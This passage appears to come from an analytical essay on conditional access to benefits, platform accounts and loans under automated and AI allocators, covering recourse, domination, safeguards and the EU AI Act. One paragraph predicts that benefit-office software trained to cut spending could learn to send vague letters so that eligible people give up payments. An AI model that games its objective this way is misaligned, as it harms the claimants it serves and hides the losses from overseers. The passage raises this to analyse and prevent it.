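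A company gains power if it can set a separate rule for each person. A common cutoff mainly changes the behavior of people who are close enough to reach it. With personal cutoffs, the company could get each person to do as much as access is worth to them.

Performative power is a maximum, so the measured effect of any real rule is a lower bound on it. In Malawi, the attendance condition added about 0.3 terms of enrolment over two years compared with unconditional payments, so the programme's power over enrolment was at least that large. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), investigators can apply performative power to any outcome without first modelling the whole market.

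High performative power does not mean that a condition is working well. In Hardt and colleagues' model, people change their features but not the quality the company wants to predict, so all of the change is gaming. A benefit office that drives people to send hundreds of useless job applications has a lot of power over what they do, but it may have no effect on whether they find work.

### Other explanations

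Differences between recipients could partly explain why conditions look better in Malawi than in Britain. The main Malawi trial recruited girls who were already in school and only had to stay there. British claimants who were later sanctioned had been earning less than half as much as other claimants. Within the Malawi trial, random assignment rules out such differences as the reason conditional payments raised enrolment more than unconditional ones. Some Malawian girls who had already dropped out did return to school, which suggests that the programme could also help girls who were harder to help, though not necessarily because of the condition.

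Help given alongside a threat can also make the threat look more effective than it is. After warnings, Uber drivers took more efficient routes and stopped closer to the places riders had requested, according to Savchuk. Susan Athey, one of the researchers, thinks many drivers had not known they were below average. The dashboard experiment supports this, since information alone helped the worst drivers. Sanctioned claimants in the Netherlands also got extra advice. In both cases, the threat alone probably did less than the headline results suggest. This objection is weaker for the Malawi result, because both paid groups received money and help with school fees.

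A third possibility is that people comply when they benefit from the required behaviour. The compliance rule already accounts for this, because a personal benefit helps offset the burden of complying. But British sanctions had poor results even though claimants benefit from finding work. One reason may be that the required tasks often did little to help them find a job.

The five differences fit the evidence better than any one of these explanations, but with only nine cases they are partly a way of organising the results. Trials that change one feature at a time, such as the accuracy of the record or the ease of returning, would test them properly.

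### Wages, benefits and coins

The compliance rule treats a wage, a public benefit and a handful of coins the same way, although people receive them for different reasons. If someone cannot do a job, ending the wage at least stops the employer from paying for work it does not get. A state provides health insurance because people get ill, so taking it from someone who is too ill to work defeats its purpose.

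Benefits are also part of what workers can fall back on if they leave or lose a job, so attaching conditions to them can make workers more afraid of losing their jobs, even those who have never claimed anything. People who lose a benefit usually have no other public programme to turn to.

In the coin game, compliance produces the goods being allocated, because returned coins fund the next round's offers. The game resembles a fishery or a shared savings fund much more than it resembles Medicaid, where a member's 80 hours of volunteering add nothing to the insurance budget. The learned allocator's success in sustaining a pool is therefore weak evidence for making medical care conditional on work.

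## What changes when an AI system controls access

Little of the harm in these cases required AI. Arkansas took away people's health insurance using a website and a monthly deadline, and the Australian software applied rules officials had written in advance. If an AI system took over either scheme, there would still be faulty records, unread letters and people who cannot comply. The system could also bring five changes, some of which have already begun.

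| Change | Observed so far | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper monitoring | Uber scores driving from phone sensors, and Nebraska checks most members against databases | Software that reads every job application for signs of effort |
| Conditions set per person | Koster's learned allocator made each player a separate offer, in a game | An employer or benefit office that sets each person's condition by what they will put up with |
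| Rules that shift as the system learns | Researchers retrained Koster's allocator between experiments | Benefit rules that change from week to week |
| One error repeated widely | Australia's software unlawfully cancelled 985 payments, though it had learned nothing | One model's mistake repeated across many institutions |
| Control over several goods | One company's removal of a driver in Chicago shuts the driver out of the others, because of a licence rule | One score that affects work, housing and credit |

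Easier monitoring can help people who comply, because an allocator with better records can rely on smaller sanctions. But the allocator can also check things that previously took too much work to check. A work coach doesn't have time to read every job application a claimant sends, but a language model could read them all, and claimants could also use one to write them.

Conditions set separately for each person matter most to people with poor alternatives. Suppose access to an app is worth $60, $80 and $100 a week more to three drivers than their next best options. The company wants unpaid effort from them, such as accepting bad trips. If it has to ask the same of everyone, its best choice is to ask for just under $60 worth, which gets it almost $180 and leaves two of the drivers clearly better off than if they quit. With a separate condition for each driver, it can get almost $240 and leave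 all three barely better off than if they quit, and the driver with the worst alternatives gets the hardest condition. An allocator with a different goal could use the same information to ask less of someone who is ill.

A system that keeps learning might correct a bad rule sooner than Australia did. But someone who finds out in March how to keep their payments cannot rely on that information in June, and anyone hearing their appeal has to reconstruct the version of the system that made the decision.

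Shared errors are worse when people would otherwise have a second chance. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject about 12 in every 100,000 suitable people. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, all three will reject 5,000. Linking access to several goods does similar damage, because someone who misses an appointment, and would once have risked only a benefit, could also lose the job or flat they would have fallen back on.

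### Why an allocator might hide the way back

People who lose access need to know how to regain it. Computer scientists use the term "recourse" for a change the person can make to reverse the decision, such as paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. Research on recourse has mostly assumed that institutions will provide it when asked. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) argues that an institution pursuing its own interests will often withhold it.

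In this model, a bank's software refuses some applicants and chooses which of them to advise. The advice reveals part of the rule because it describes someone who would only just be approved. Applicants share what they learn, for example on an online forum. Those with advice can make the recommended change, and anyone can lie by copying the details of a person who qualifies. Applicants choose whichever available option costs less, or give up if every option costs more than the loan is worth. The bank gains one unit from each loan that is repaid and loses one from each default.

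Suppose the bank advises one applicant, who pays off her debts, gets a loan and repays it. She also posts her details online, and four people copy them. One of the four repays and three default. The bank has gained two units and lost three, so it would have done better to tell her nothing.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with data on law students, incomes and German borrowers. They drew the costs of improving and lying at random, and gave each piece of information a 70% chance of becoming public. As the software advised more of the people it had refused, the share who improved generally fell and the share who lied rose.

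The model assumes that the bank cannot tell a true report from a false one, that applicants do not know the rule unless someone shares it, and that the bank can roughly estimate how hard it would be for applicants to lie or improve. These assumptions fit Nebraska's income checks badly, since a member gains nothing by copying another member's wages if the state already has the payroll data. They fit fraud checks better. If Uber had told Gregory Hardin exactly what would prove that both phones were his, people who rent out their accounts could have supplied the same proof. The company has a real reason for secrecy, but that secrecy leaves an honest driver with no way to regain access.

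Chen and colleagues' preferred remedy is a subsidy, in which a government or charity pays part of the cost of real improvement, for example by funding free classes on managing money. In the simulations, as the cost of improving approached zero, almost everyone chose to improve and lying disappeared. Smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because only people who could already nearly afford to improve could use them. The study leaves open how to weigh the expense against the benefits.

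Fines for lying and audits of applicants would also discourage manipulation, but both require a way to detect lies, and mistakes would lead to large fines for honest people. But an institution that can easily check the facts has less need for subsidies or secrecy.

An allocator can also profit from confusion even when nobody is lying. Suppose a benefit office trains software to reduce spending and lets it choose the wording of letters. If a vague letter leads 5% of 10,000 eligible people to give up $300 a month, the office saves $150,000 a month. The software could learn to use the vague letter without anyone intending it. This is a prediction based on how such training works. The office could prevent it by lowering the software's score for every benefit wrongly lost, but someone would first have to find those losses.

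### Domination

Even if an allocator explains everything and has never cut anyone off unfairly, the philosopher Philip Pettit would ask what stops it from doing so. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will, even without using it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves them alone. The slave still has to stay in favour and could lose everything if the master's mood changed.

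On this view, a driver with a perfect record is already worse off if the company could close the account for any reason. The compliance rule misses this because it counts only what people could lose and how likely they are to lose it. Pettit does accept some kinds of power. A court can imprison people without dominating them if the law binds it and citizens can effectively challenge what it does.

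Clear rules and a real ability to leave can limit domination. The political theorist Frank Lovett holds that domination depends partly on how hard it is to leave and on whether effective rules constrain the stronger party. Robert Taylor puts more weight on the ability to leave, because a worker who can easily change employers has little to fear from any one employer's whims. A driver who can switch from Uber to Lyft has some of this protection, but someone on Medicaid usually has none.

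Clear rules protect people less when they can't leave the system. The proportional rule in the coin game was simple to state but still locked players out permanently. An operator that can retrain its allocator at any time can also change the rules, so publishing them protects people only if something prevents sudden changes.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply to Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. If they are right, an allocator with an excellent and stable record may need only light supervision, whereas on Pettit's view it needs outside checks however well it has behaved.

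### Six safeguards

An unconditional floor limits the damage from every mistake and keeps people who have nothing left to contribute from being locked out. But it also weakens the incentive to comply. In the first example of the compliance rule, a floor worth 300 would weaken the threat exactly as the better outside option did, and the person would stop complying. The allocator could restore compliance by catching 30% of the people who ignore the condition instead of 20%. That would raise the threat to 50, more than the 40 the person gives up by complying, with no extra harm to those who comply. A harder problem is that some goods cannot be divided. Half a transplant is useless, and a company cannot let a driver accused of assault keep a few passengers, though it could still guarantee the driver some income.

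If conditions had to be related to the good, an allocator could not use one thing people need as a way to control the rest of their lives. Das recalls a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on its own ideas of social worth. But a strict version of this safeguard would also forbid useful conditions, such as the Malawi programme's link between cash and school attendance, because cash has no special connection with school. A loose version would forbid very little, since a government can always argue that work is good for people's health and so belongs in a health programme. The safeguard is most useful against rules that link one good to another, such as a rule that takes away someone's housing because of a dispute at work.

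Automatic verification spares people the paperwork that led to most of Nebraska's recorded coverage losses. But it requires the state to combine records of people's pay, health and studies, which reduces their privacy and makes further conditions easier to add. It also helps people least when they are missing from the records. Chen and colleagues note that a bank may offer recourse only to applicants whose details it can easily check, so someone who works for cash could face more paperwork and get less help with it. An allocator can reduce this harm by accepting a matching record as proof of compliance but not treating a missing one as proof of noncompliance.

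Notice lets people correct a mistake while they still have access. In Australia, many cases heading for suspension ended during the notice period. For most benefits, giving notice costs a few more days of payments to people who will lose them anyway. The case against notice is strongest when someone may endanger others. No passenger should have to ride with a driver whom the company has good reason to suspect of assault, so the company can suspend that driver immediately and give reasons at the same time. But this exception should depend on evidence of danger in the particular case, or a company could avoid giving notice by calling every removal a safety matter. The notice also has to explain how to fix the problem, which an operator cannot do if it does not understand its own system's decision.

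Keeping access during an appeal shifts the burden of delay to the allocator, which often controls how long the appeal takes. Suppose 100 people appeal against losing $300 a month, the appeals take two months and 30 succeed. If everyone is paid in the meantime, $42,000 goes to the 70 who lose, and the other 30 avoid two months without the money. The main objection is that people with no case will appeal to delay the loss, which lengthens the queue for everyone else. Making people repay the money if they lose would discourage this, but it would also deter honest people who are unsure of winning. If the good is a shelter bed, someone else goes without it during the appeal. If the person may be dangerous, protection has to be provided as income, as with the floor.

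Das describes audits that check people's answers afterwards to encourage honesty. Auditors can check an allocator's decisions in the same way, and estimating Chicago's error rate need not cost much. If 10% of the city's 30,000 driver removals were wrong, a random sample of 400 would usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%. At five hours per case, checking the sample would take one person about a year. A greater difficulty is that auditors can repeat the allocator's mistake, as the Australian agencies' own checks did. Auditors should therefore start from the law and speak to the people affected. Some cases, such as an uncorroborated report of assault, will still be unresolved, and auditors should count these separately.

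### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. Its ban on social scoring has applied to governments and companies since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

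The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a town that scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. The score counts late library books and too little volunteering. Another example is a labour agency that uses marital status and addiction to help decide which unemployed people get support. Rewards can also fall under the Act's ban, because favouring some people means treating others less well.

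The guidelines exempt lawful evaluations for a specific purpose if the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate. A European country could pass a law like Medicaid's work requirement, which counts volunteering, and use AI to enforce it. The ban might not apply if losing health insurance were a proportionate response to falling short of the required hours.

The high-risk rules allow a system but regulate how organisations build and use it, for example by requiring risk management and human oversight. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour, monitors their performance or helps decide whether to end their contracts. It also includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* states that the entry on benefits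 covers software that only recommends a decision to an official or flags a claim for a fraud investigation.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems introduced before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A delivery company that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore use it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. It is unclear whether continued learning from new data counts as a design change. The Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk was still a draft in May 2026 and had no clear date for a final version, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines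 after delays*.

| Kind of conditional access | Banned as social scoring? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends stopping someone's unemployment benefit | Only if it uses unrelated data or the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate | Yes |
| AI closes a courier's account | Same test | Yes |
| An app averages passengers' star ratings without using AI | No | No |
| Software stops a payment under fixed rules that officials wrote | No | No |
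| AI checks whether a health insurance claim is valid | Same test as for benefits | No |
| AI gives a shop's best customers faster refunds | No, if others keep the standard process | No |

The Act's definition of AI leaves a large gap by excluding programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Australia's payment suspensions. For private services, the high-risk list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the handling of health insurance claims. An insurer could therefore use AI to help refuse payment for someone's treatment without having to meet the high-risk rules.

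The ban also does little about sudden cut-offs. It applies only to evaluations made over a period of time, so it would probably not cover a driver who lost an account because of one new phone. Even the high-risk rules do not guarantee a minimum income or access during an appeal. The Platform Work Directive adds a right to human review for platform workers.

Data protection law fills some of the gaps. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the privacy think tank FPF, describes a ruling by the EU's highest court that people are entitled to meaningful information about how an automated decision system produced their score. This helps them find errors, but an institution might explain a score without telling them how to improve it.

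The ban's practical effect is still uncertain. *Red Lines* reported in March 2026 that no regulator had announced any action under it. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules did not apply until 2 August 2026. Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of bans yet, mainly because they had little experience applying it. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* rejects the view that the ban will have no practical effect on scoring already in use in Europe.

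The most worrying exception concerns refugees. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not affect AI systems that use data on "behavioural compliance" in refugee camps for decisions about resettlement or employment, as long as migration law procedures ensure that the treatment is justified and proportionate. Few people have worse alternatives than someone waiting in a camp, so a threat to withhold resettlement could make them put up with almost anything.
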